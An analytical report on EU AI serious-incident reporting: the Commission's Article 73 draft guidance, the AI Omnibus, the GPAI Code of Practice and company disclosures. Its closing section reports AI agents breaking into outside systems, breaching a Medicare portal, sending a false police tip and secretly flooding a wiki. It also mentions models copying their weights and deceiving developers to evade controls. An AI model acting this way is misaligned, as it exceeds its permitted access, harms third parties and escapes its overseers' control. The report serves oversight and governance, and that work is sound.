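Providers of high-risk AI systems appear to have only draft guidance, whereas payment companies had seven years of adopted guidelines with numerical thresholds. The Commission published the draft, together with a reporting form, on 26 September 2025, about ten months before the duty to report serious incidents under Article 73 of the AI Act began to apply. The text is unfinished. In several places "[…]" replaces an example or a condition, and a sentence on when to contact notified bodies (the organisations that certify some products) stops at a colon.

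### What counts as a serious incident

The Act defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning" that leads to one of four kinds of harm, but it doesn't define either of those words. In the draft, the European Commission proposes that a system malfunctions if it doesn't perform as intended or falls short of the performance stated in its technical documentation. Its examples include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and temporary downtime. Nearly every AI system misclassifies something, so this test excludes few systems.

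It is also unclear how the test applies to errors the provider expected. Suppose a provider documents that its system for ranking emergency calls underrates 2% of urgent ones, and a caller dies after such an error. The system performed as documented, so there was arguably no malfunction, but misclassification is on the Commission's list.

The malfunction must also have caused the harm, directly or indirectly. Under the draft, this means that the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred, or probably would not have occurred, without the malfunction. A human decision between the malfunction and the harm doesn't break the causal link. If recruitment software discards qualified women and the employer considers only the remaining applicants, the software has indirectly caused the harm. The Commission excludes harm that results from unexpected use or unexpected errors by users. It is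 probably foreseeable that a recruiter will trust the shortlist without checking it, but probably not that a landlord will use the same software to choose tenants.

Two of the draft's four examples of indirect harm concern medical software that misreads a scan or classifies a patient as low risk. They illustrate causation well but would rarely lead to a report under Article 73. Diagnostic software is usually a medical device, and the article requires reports about such devices only for breaches of fundamental rights. An injury would normally fall under the separate rules on medical devices.

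For each kind of harm, the Commission adds detail that the Act lacks:

| Harm | Wording of the Act | What the draft adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Health | "Serious harm" | Includes hospitalisation, temporary impairment of a body function and serious psychological disease |
| Critical infrastructure | "Serious and irreversible disruption" | Irreversible if, for example, someone must rebuild physical infrastructure or can't restore essential records |
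| Fundamental rights | "Infringement of obligations" under EU law that protect them | Only infringements that interfere significantly with rights on a large scale |
| Property | "Serious harm" | The property can no longer serve its purpose, and the damage exceeds 5% of the purchase price |
| Environment | "Serious harm" | Depends on the original condition of the environment and on how long-lasting, extensive and reversible the damage is |

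The threshold for health is fairly low, since one night in hospital could be enough. For fundamental rights, the Commission itself added the requirement of large scale. It argues that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that call for no action, as happened with the first thresholds for payment incidents.

Law firms interpreted this part of the draft differently. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) told clients that one-off or minor breaches of rights are not reportable. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) cited the draft's example of a person refused a loan because of a flawed credit score, and expected the reporting duty to be broad. The draft supports both readings, because the example of a single refused loan appears under causation and the large-scale requirement comes several paragraphs later.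 Freshfields' reading fits the whole draft better. But the Act itself doesn't require large scale, so a provider that doesn't report a single case is relying on a narrower reading that a court might reject.

### When the deadline starts

Article 73 sets two time limits for reporting an incident. A provider must report immediately after it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a "reasonable likelihood" of one. It must also report within 15 days, or 10 or 2 days in the most serious cases, after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer (the organisation using the system) becomes aware of the incident.

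The Commission's draft does not explain when a provider counts as aware of an incident. A provider could argue that it must first be reasonably certain, which is the standard for data breaches, but an authority could reply that the first credible complaint was enough. The provider can avoid this dispute by sending an incomplete initial report, which the Act allows.

Providers have two days to report some incidents, including a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. The Commission explains that this limit applies only if the infringement is also a serious incident. A biased hiring tool that the same provider sells in three or more countries might qualify. The draft's examples of collective interests are environmental protection, public health and the functioning of democratic institutions, so it is uncertain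 whether equal treatment of job applicants counts, which would give the provider two days to report instead of 15.

### From a skewed shortlist to a report

Suppose the hiring-software company launches a new product in January 2028, after the postponed rules have started to apply to such systems. A Spanish retailer uses it to screen 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the software puts forward 120 of the men and 40 of the women. One of the draft's examples of a reportable breach is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their gender.

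| Day | What happens | What the Act requires | What only the draft says |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The retailer notices the gap | A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities | "Immediately" means within 24 hours |
| 1 | The retailer writes to the provider | If the retailer can't reach the provider, it takes over the provider's duties | The provider counts as unreachable if it doesn't answer within 24 hours |
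| 2–7 | The provider tests the software with matched CVs | It must report once a causal link is reasonably likely | The link exists if the women would probably not have suffered the harm without the fault, even if a recruiter made the final decision |
| 8 | The provider finds that the software marks down career breaks, and reports to the Spanish authority | The report goes to the country where the incident occurred | The breach must be large in scale; if the location is unknown, the deployer's place of business counts |
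| 9–15 | The authorities respond | The market surveillance authority must act within seven days and inform the bodies that protect fundamental rights | The provider must answer the authorities within 24 hours |

The uncertainty about awareness doesn't matter here, because the provider finds the cause on day 8 and must then report at once. It would matter if the tests took a month. If the retailer's letter made the provider aware on day 1, it would have to report by day 16, before the tests were finished.

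The provider will also want to repair the software on day 8. Under Article 73, it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission lists software updates and configuration changes among the alterations to consider. The provider should report before installing the repair and keep a copy of the faulty version. In the meantime, it can ask the retailer to stop using the software, which protects applicants without destroying evidence.

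The retailer must notify once it has "identified" a serious incident, but its only evidence is a difference in percentages, which might reflect the applicants' qualifications. The Commission sets a 24-hour deadline but doesn't explain how certain the retailer must be. It also doesn't say whether a shortlist can count as a breach if no court or equality body has yet found discrimination.

### Overlapping reporting duties

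The same event can fall under several EU laws. Banks report technology failures under DORA, and operators of energy, water and transport networks report disruptions under the NIS2 directive on cybersecurity and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. If an equivalent reporting duty already exists for a system listed in Annex III, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights.

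Suppose a bank develops its own credit-scoring model, and the model stops working for a day. The bank would report the outage under DORA if it is major. If the model instead rejects most applicants from postcodes where many residents belong to an ethnic minority, the bank would report that under Article 73. The draft contains a similar example. According to Freshfields, the Commission's form has a field for other reporting duties, so an authority can see that two reports concern the same event.

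The draft is less clear about critical infrastructure. In one passage, the Commission writes that a disruption reported under NIS2 should also count as a serious incident under the AI Act if it is irreversible and an AI system caused it. Later, it writes that the duty to report covers only fundamental rights for AI systems in critical infrastructure. If so, the long explanation of irreversible disruption would have little practical use. DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) warned that operators might have to notify three authorities in parallel, which suggests that the draft had not settled the point.

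The Commission promised to explain the overlaps later and asked respondents for examples of them. Another duty has since taken effect, requiring manufacturers of products with digital elements to report severe security incidents from 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page.

### How the AI Omnibus overtook the draft

On 19 November 2025, twelve days after the consultation closed, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed the amendments that became the AI Omnibus. They entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), six days before Article 73 began to apply.

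The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), as adopted, changed who receives some of the incident reports. A provider reports to the AI Office if its high-risk system is built on a general-purpose model developed by the provider or another company in its group, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The rule for systems built on a company's own model has exceptions, including critical infrastructure, regulated products and certain systems provided by banks or police forces.

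The AI Office must pass the information to the authority of the country where the provider or its legal representative is based, which may not be the country where the harm occurred. If a model developer with a representative in Ireland sells a hiring tool that discriminates in Spain, the AI Office must inform the Irish authority, but the new paragraph does not expressly require it to inform the Spanish one. The draft, which predates this change, still directs every provider of a high-risk system to report to the authorities where the incident occurred.

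The draft is also out of date on machinery. The Commission had named machinery as a product to which Article 73 applies. The Omnibus then moved it to the part of Annex I where the article does not apply directly, and instructed the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

A less visible problem is that the draft relies on several rules in the postponed part of the Act. For systems such as hiring software, the deployer's duty under Article 26 to inform the provider starts only on 2 December 2027. The same date applies to the technical documentation against which a provider would measure a malfunction, and to the Article 17 requirement to have procedures for reporting serious incidents. A provider whose system already falls under Article 73 must therefore report incidents even though its customers have no duty under the Act to tell it about them.

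### No sign of a final version

Latham & Watkins expected the Commission to publish a final version that would apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the consultation page, the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), still had only the draft. The Commission appears not to have published a final text by early December 2026, so there is no adopted version to compare with the draft.

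Most of the criticism on record comes from law firms that wrote while the consultation was open. DLA Piper reported that the vague terms in the Act's definition had drawn "broad industry criticism" from companies trying to build reporting systems. The draft guidance partly responded to that criticism of the Act. Latham & Watkins took the draft's many placeholders as a sign that the Commission would refine the scope further, and called the reporting form extensive given the short deadlines.

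### Reasons to prepare early and reasons to wait

One argument for publishing drafts early is that companies need time to build an incident procedure. A provider has to decide who reads complaints, who may contact an authority at the weekend and how to preserve evidence. *Serious AI incidents* (2025), a commentary by the consultancy 2B Advice, told companies that October 2025 was the right time to review their processes and set up reporting channels. Latham & Watkins also advised starting early, and noted that failing to report can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Both firms sell compliance services, so they have an interest in giving this advice, but the reasoning is sound for a company that expects to need the procedure soon.

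The argument for waiting is that companies that act on a draft may have to do the work twice. The EBA's 2020 draft on payment incidents carried the same risk, but the AI draft was even less settled, and from November 2025 companies knew that lawmakers might amend the Act itself.

A provider might weigh these costs as follows, using invented figures. If it prepares early, there is an even chance that it will have to spend €30,000 revising its draft-based procedure to match the final text, so preparing early has an expected extra cost of €15,000. If it waits and a serious incident occurs in the meantime, improvising a report and defending the mistakes in it will cost €300,000. With a 2% chance of such an incident, waiting has an expected cost of €6,000 and is cheaper than preparing early. With a 10% chance, the expected cost of waiting rises to €30,000, so preparing early is cheaper. The two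 options cost the same at 5%.

The Omnibus pushed many providers below that point, because few systems will fall under the duty before December 2027. Providers need a contact person, a complaints channel and a way to preserve evidence under any version of the guidance, so a sensible provider would set these up now. It would wait for the final text before applying the 5% threshold for property damage, which the Commission could still remove.

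### Whether the draft changed what companies do

There is little public evidence that the draft guidance changed what companies did. Companies rarely publish their incident procedures or customer contracts, and nobody seems to have surveyed providers on whether they adapted theirs to the draft. The advice from law firms shows only that companies had an opportunity to act on it.

Compliance products offer weak evidence of the draft's influence. *Serious incident reporting*, a guide by the software vendor Standard Intelligence, uses examples that closely match those in the draft, including recruitment tools that discriminate against a significant number of applicants and credit scores that reject whole neighbourhoods. It calls the latter a large-scale infringement, although the Act contains no such threshold. If the vendor took this from the draft, its customers may be applying the Commission's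 provisional reading without knowing its source. Van Dam found similar unattributed borrowing in Dutch farm rules. But the guide doesn't show how many providers use it or whether they changed their procedures.

Evidence that companies deliberately waited is just as weak. In June, Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks were pleased about the postponement. But a bank could welcome the extra time and still keep preparing, and the postponement covered far more than incident reporting.

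Even a clear increase in new incident procedures after September 2025 would be hard to attribute to the draft, because the binding duty was due to start in August 2026. Details that come only from the draft would be better evidence of its influence. A contract that requires customers to report serious AI incidents within 24 hours would be one clue, though NIS2 also uses a 24-hour deadline. A policy that ignores property damage below 5% of the purchase price would be stronger evidence, since a company is unlikely to have chosen that figure independently.

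There is also no finished technical standard that companies might have used to build the draft's definitions into their systems. In the Omnibus, lawmakers cited delayed standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Pustozerova and colleagues found no standard for reporting security incidents involving AI agents. They asked 23 experts what such a report should contain, and concluded that it should describe the whole sequence of steps, including the agent's memory, tools and degree of autonomy. The Commission's test of causation is harder to apply to such a sequence, because the harm may depend on a combination of steps that never occurred in testing.

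### What incident records can reveal

Researchers can't simply count the records in public databases to find how many incidents providers should be reporting. The OECD's definition of an AI incident, which the Commission reproduces in a footnote, also covers breaches of intellectual property rights and harm to communities. It is not limited to high-risk systems or to the EU, and its ordinary category does not require serious harm. Researchers would have to remove the records that don't meet the Act's conditions, often relying on a news article that doesn't explain how the system worked or whether it caused the harm.

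The best-known case of 2026 concerns the duties on general-purpose models. According to Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July and broke into another company's systems, and OpenAI informed the AI Office. Counting it would inflate an estimate of reports under Article 73, which covers high-risk systems.

Databases also miss incidents. Pustozerova and colleagues note that attacks on AI systems have produced a large academic literature but relatively few documented cases in practice, which they attribute partly to attackers' preference for cheaper methods such as phishing. Discrimination is easy to miss because a woman whom the hiring software rejects sees only her own rejection and can't know that the software put forward three times as many men. The retailer and the provider can compare the results, but the draft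 covers what to do once someone has identified an incident, not how often to make that comparison or what difference should cause concern. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, where a provider might expect to find that advice, isn't due until September 2027.

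## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The EU has a finished code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. It covers how companies should look for and report incidents, but only in its safety and security chapter, one of three. That chapter is meant for the few companies whose models carry systemic risk.

### What signing changes in law

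Article 55 of the AI Act requires these companies to assess and reduce systemic risks, keep their models secure and report serious incidents. Article 56 provides for codes of practice that explain how to do this. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that this code is adequate. In *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported the decision on 1 August 2025, the day before Article 55 began to apply.

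A signatory still has to comply with Article 55, but it can prove its compliance more easily. The European Commission promises in its *General FAQ* that enforcement will concentrate on whether signatories follow the Code. If a company had not carried out every measure immediately after signing, the AI Office would assume good faith and help it catch up. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could also expect smaller fines. This is plausible because Article 101 requires the Commission to consider commitments made in a code of practice when it sets a fine.

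The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A signatory that carried out every measure could therefore still lose a case under Article 55. It could argue that it had legitimate expectations because the Commission publicly called the Code adequate, but the Commission could cite the disclaimer in response.

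A company that doesn't sign must tell the AI Office what it does instead and explain how this meets the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which the company compares its own measures with those in the Code, so the Code remains the benchmark even for companies that rejected it. The Commission also warns that these companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. This works much like "comply or explain", except that the explanation goes to the AI Office rather than the public.

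The Commission couldn't enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models in their first year. Its powers to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Its power to fine began the same day.

### Who signed and who refused

By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies as signatories. It also listed xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, as having signed only the safety chapter.

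| Position | Companies |
| --- | --- |
| Signed | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and 14 smaller or more specialised companies |
| Signed the safety chapter only | xAI |
| Refused | Meta |
| No public position | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai |

Meta objected that the Code would hold back innovation and that Europe was taking the wrong approach to AI, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. The US administration also objected, accusing the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal shows that a large company can decline, though it then faces closer scrutiny. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it gets the Code's advantages there but has to prove in other ways that it complies with the rules on transparency and copyright.

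The list of signatories has shrunk since the launch, when it had about 26 names. Accexible, for example, was on the European Commission's list in April 2026 but not in September. It is unclear why, although signatories may withdraw at any time. The best-known developers have all stayed.

### Looking for incidents after release

In Measure 3.5, signatories promise to keep monitoring a model once it is on the market, gathering information about what it can do, how it tends to behave and what effects it has. If they run products built on the model, such as a chatbot, they monitor it there as well. The chapter lists eleven methods, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for people who find flaws, searches of public forums and known malware, and privacy-protecting analysis of logs. Signatories must take the list into account, but no method is compulsory.

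The rules on outside testing are firmer. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and they normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. A signatory is exempt if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full risk assessment.

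Under Measure 9.1, signatories also promise to review sources outside the company (police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases) and to tell users and business customers how to report an incident. A company that only waits for complaints is therefore not following the Code, even if it reports every complaint on time. Samwald and colleagues justify the measure by noting that the relevant information is often scattered and companies may have lost or overwritten it by the time they learn of an incident.

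These provisions address what share of incidents companies detect, a subject the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems largely leaves out. But they don't say how much monitoring is enough. The Code requires "appropriate" monitoring, so one signatory could analyse millions of conversations a day and another a small sample, and both could claim to comply.

### What happens to a near miss

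The Code also has rules for near misses. Suppose an AI agent starts deleting a hospital's patient records during routine maintenance, and a technician stops it in time. The company doesn't have to file an incident report, under the Act or under the Code. But under the Code it has three other things to do:

- It takes the event into account when it lists the risks of its models (Measure 2.1).
- It reviews its safety framework, the document that describes how it manages risk, if the event suggests that a model's risks are not acceptable (Measure 1.3).
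- It updates its Model Report, the safety file it must give the AI Office for each model, if the event seriously weakens its argument that the risks are acceptable (Measure 7.6). The AI Office then gets the new version within five business days of its approval.

The last two also apply to near misses involving a competitor's similar model. If a serious incident happens later, the company should include any related pattern of near misses in its report. The AI Office could therefore learn of the hospital case within weeks, after a later accident, or never, depending largely on the company's judgement.

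Even this is more than most governments have. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) reviewed 24 countries in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### Deadlines and contents of a report

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but does not specify a number of days. Commitment 9 of the Code sets deadlines that depend on the harm. Most of them match those in Article 73 for high-risk systems.

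| What the model's involvement led to | First report under the Code | Article 73 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights or a model copying itself out of secure storage | 5 days | No such category |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 for a widespread infringement |

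The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the company's response, and any action the company recommends to the authorities. The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must include a root cause analysis, with the inputs and outputs that led to the harm and any safeguards that failed. The company keeps its records for at least five years.

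Suppose a newspaper reports on day 0 that a man has died after following a chatbot's medical advice. The developer sees the article on day 3 and finds the conversation in its logs on day 8. The developer's first report is due by day 18, ten days after the company became aware that its model was involved. Updates are due by days 46 and 74. If the company completes its corrective measures on day 90, the final report is due by day 150. But if the article named the chatbot, the AI Office could argue that the company was already aware on day 3, making the first report due by day 13.

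The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, but a breach is not among the four kinds of harm that make an incident serious under the Act. Under the Code, the Act's definition prevails if the two conflict. If a model copies its own weights to an outside server and a technician deletes the copy an hour later, a signatory could argue that none of the four harms has occurred and that it has nothing to report. The AI Office could reply that the five-day deadline would then have little purpose, since almost any breach that caused one of those harms already falls under another deadline. The question became a practical one in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems.

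Much of this goes beyond the Act, which doesn't set fixed reporting deadlines for these models, list sources to search, cover near misses or require companies to keep incident records for five years. A company that hasn't signed the Code can legally report a death on day 12 if the delay was justified. But it would probably have to explain in its gap analysis why it doesn't follow the Code's ten-day deadline.

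### The template and other guidance on the Code

On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a form for reporting serious incidents. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) says that companies can use the form to show that they comply with Article 55(1)(c), and that its fields match the information required under Commitment 9. The Commission expected the form to make reports more consistent, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025).

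*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, found that companies report each incident in stages, but the form has no field to show whether a report is the first, an update or the final one. The Commission says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the firm doubted that this would hold in practice. That doubt could matter more than the missing field, because a company that expects a report to lead to an investigation has a reason to interpret "serious incident" narrowly.

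The Code now has its own guidance. The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories that discusses how to apply it. In October 2026, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret Commitment 8, which covers who in a company is responsible for systemic risk, including the response to serious incidents. The report contains a legal analysis and a detailed checklist for the measure that most needed clarification.

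### The White House commitments as a test of promises alone

An earlier set of voluntary commitments gives some idea of what companies do when no law backs their promises. Fifteen AI companies made eight commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks with governments and other companies in the group, and protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model.

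Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had joined only five months before the cut-off. On model-weight security, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

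A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company could have excellent security and still score nothing. Companies have good reasons to keep security details private, and only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything. Some of the low scorers hardly develop models of their own, so they had few weights to protect. A high score isn't evidence that a promise changed anything, because OpenAI might have done the same work without it. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did because of a commitment, partly so that this work can be distinguished from what they would have done anyway.

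The White House set up no system for monitoring the commitments. The Code allows stronger monitoring, because the AI Office gets full access to safety frameworks and Model Reports and can now fine companies for breaking the underlying law. But the public may see only summaries, which companies have to publish only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so outside researchers still have much the same difficulty checking compliance.

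### Incident reporting before and after

The best before-and-after evidence comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI and publishes a regular index of company safety practices. The index's incident-reporting indicator covers whether a company has publicly committed to telling governments, other developers or the public about dangerous events, including near misses, whether it has a procedure for classifying and reporting them, and what it has already disclosed. The institute collected one round of evidence in November 2025 (Future of Life Institute, 2025) and another that ended on 3 June 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *AI Safety Index*, 2026).

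| Company | Code | November 2025 | June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Signed | No incident-reporting framework found | Procedure for detecting, classifying and reporting incidents, with a designated incident commander |
| OpenAI | Signed | None found, though it described internal response plans | No written requirement to notify any outside body |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | None found; aims to inform governments if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk | The same aim |
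| Mistral | Signed | Not assessed | Nothing found |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | None found | Nothing found |
| Meta | Refused | None found | Promises authorities risk summaries "as appropriate" and an updated safety report after a major incident |

Of the five companies that had signed the safety chapter, only Anthropic had a public reporting procedure almost a year later. OpenAI's entry is the most surprising, because the company had signed Commitment 9 and the entry is based on its own answer to the institute's survey. OpenAI may have meant that it had no policy beyond its legal duties. Google DeepMind, Mistral and xAI may have procedures that they have shown only to the AI Office. It is unclear whether Mistral has a model with systemic risk, and the chapter requires little of a company that doesn't.

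Safety frameworks show a similar mix of progress and gaps. Twelve companies published one after a summit in Seoul in May 2024, more than a year before the Code, so the Code can't have caused them to exist. Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored all twelve on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The scores were low, and the frameworks were often too vague to tell whether a company had kept its commitments. By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller versions, but the Future of Life Institute still found that some lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or clear rules on who makes decisions. Mistral had signed both the Seoul commitments and the Code but had not published a framework.

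In the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development on their own if their models became too dangerous. The three that signed the Code didn't necessarily break it by doing so. Under the Code, they promised to proceed only if a model's risks are acceptable, but each company writes its own criteria for that.

### Signatories compared with other companies

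The five companies that signed the safety chapter average 1.59 on the institute's overall score, which runs from 0 to 4.3, and the four others average 0.89. But the signatories range from Anthropic, with the highest score of all nine companies (2.66), to Mistral, with the lowest (0.33). Signing the Code also accounts for part of the gap between the averages, because it is one of the index's 37 indicators.

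Changes in rank over time are more informative, and they don't show a benefit from signing the Code. Between the two most recent editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth without signing, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. These changes are weak evidence either way, because with so few companies, one new document or scandal can move a company several places.

A German study by Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026, *MÖVE*) found almost no difference in transparency between providers that had signed the code and those that hadn't. The study compared language models for use in public offices and also scored how transparent their providers were. Signatories averaged 27.6 points and non-signatories 26.3, and most of the gap came from a single group of questions. The study didn't cover incident reporting, where the gap could be larger or smaller.

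### California's law and other causes

Anthropic had a reason besides the Code to write its new procedure, which looks like the Code's clearest success. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. It also requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act sets a reporting limit of 72 hours.

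SB 53 covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that clearly increases the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody is harmed. Under the Code, deception that harms nobody might be only a near miss. A company preparing for both SB 53 and the Code would therefore need to detect some events only because of the California law.

Anthropic's procedure dates from February 2026 and refers to both the AI Act and the California law. Staff decide whether an event is a "Serious AI Incident", which is close to the EU term, or a "Critical Safety Incident", the Californian term. EU law evidently influenced the document, but the term "serious incident" comes from the Act, not the Code. According to the institute's summary, the company reports within statutory deadlines, and no statute contains the Code's five-day limit. A policy that included that limit, or updates every four weeks,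 would be much better evidence that the Code itself had an effect.

Meta's case helps a little to separate these causes. Meta is subject to the AI Act and SB 53, and although it refused to sign the Code, it still published a fuller framework and new promises about incidents. This suggests that binding law, or pressure from the public and competitors, can lead a company to publish such documents even if it hasn't signed the Code. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the Commission expects Meta to measure its own practices against the Code.

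### Whether the Code asked for anything new

Some of the Code's measures describe what large developers were already doing. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, July 2025) compared the safety measures in the Code's third draft with companies' public documents. For most measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies. If companies signed the Code mainly because they already did most of what it recommends, high compliance would be little evidence of its effect.

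The comparison is limited evidence for that view. A passage in a policy can be relevant to a measure and still fall well short of it, and the researchers did not check whether companies followed their policies. Incident reporting also looks like an exception, since the Future of Life Institute found no reporting framework at any of the five American developers in November 2025, four months after the Code appeared.

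Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that leaving discretion to providers and letting industry help write standards could weaken the limits on AI agents. But they also find that the Code demands extensive measures against misuse, which the Act itself addresses relatively little.

Supporters reply that a code can be useful even if the best companies change nothing, because it sets a floor for the rest. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the safety chapter as a "minimum standard of practice" that may influence what people expect of AI developers worldwide. A written standard also makes it harder for a leading company to drop a practice quietly when competition increases. The company could still withdraw from the Code, but would then have to show the AI Office what it does instead.

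If the Code is raising minimum standards, the change should appear first at the companies with the weakest practices. By June 2026 no such change was visible in public. xAI and Mistral had both signed the Code, but neither had published anything on reporting incidents. However, the Commission could not demand their documents or fine them until August 2026, after all of these assessments. Banks, by contrast, knew that the ECB had some comparable binding powers when they complied with its dividend request.

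## Which AI incidents companies reported in 2026

In mid-2026, about a year after the Code of Practice came out, companies had to apply the reporting rules for general-purpose models to real incidents. AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks without a person directing each step, had entered or misused other organisations' systems. The main cases involved agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both signed the Code. The two companies had to decide what to tell the AI Office, and when, under a legal definition that did not clearly fit what had happened.

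### What the agents did and whom the companies told

In July, OpenAI's models broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In May, thousands of OpenAI's agents had begun posting messages on a German-language wiki for programmers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Outside researchers say that OpenAI's agents also targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, that month. OpenAI replied that the agents had done harmless tasks there and retrieved public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit a security flaw, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

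An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two cases that Anthropic disclosed later. In one, a model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. In the other, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

| Incident | Who revealed it | When the company knew | Whom it told | Formal report to the AI Office |
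| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI | By July | The public and the AI Office | Yes |
| German wiki, from May | Outside researchers, on 4 September | Weeks before it commented publicly | The public, on 5 September | Disputed |
| RubyGems, May | Outside researchers, on 11 September | Unclear | The public, after the researchers | No, according to the Commission |
| Three organisations, mid-2026 | Anthropic | By the end of July | The public, and the AI Office through voluntary documents | Unclear |
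| Visa applications, May and August | Anthropic, in October | Unclear | The US government | Unclear |
| False police tip, July | Anthropic, in October | Late September | The police, in early October | Unclear |

The delays arose at different stages. Anthropic took about two months to detect the police tip, but then notified the police fairly quickly. OpenAI already knew about the wiki but said nothing for weeks, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*.

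OpenAI was also slow to report an incident in Australia, where one of its agents breached a Medicare statistics portal. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the company waited a month after discovering the breach and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked.

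The Code's deadlines start only when a company becomes aware that its model was involved. A company that takes ten weeks to notice a break-in and reports it four days later has met the five-day deadline. If it had noticed on the first day and waited ten weeks to report, it would have missed the deadline, even though the AI Office would have heard at almost the same time.

### Whether OpenAI reported the wiki

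The wiki had received about 20 edits in the decade before the agents left roughly 17,000 posts on it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reconstructed deleted pages from the edit history and published their findings on 4 September. OpenAI confirmed the episode the next day.

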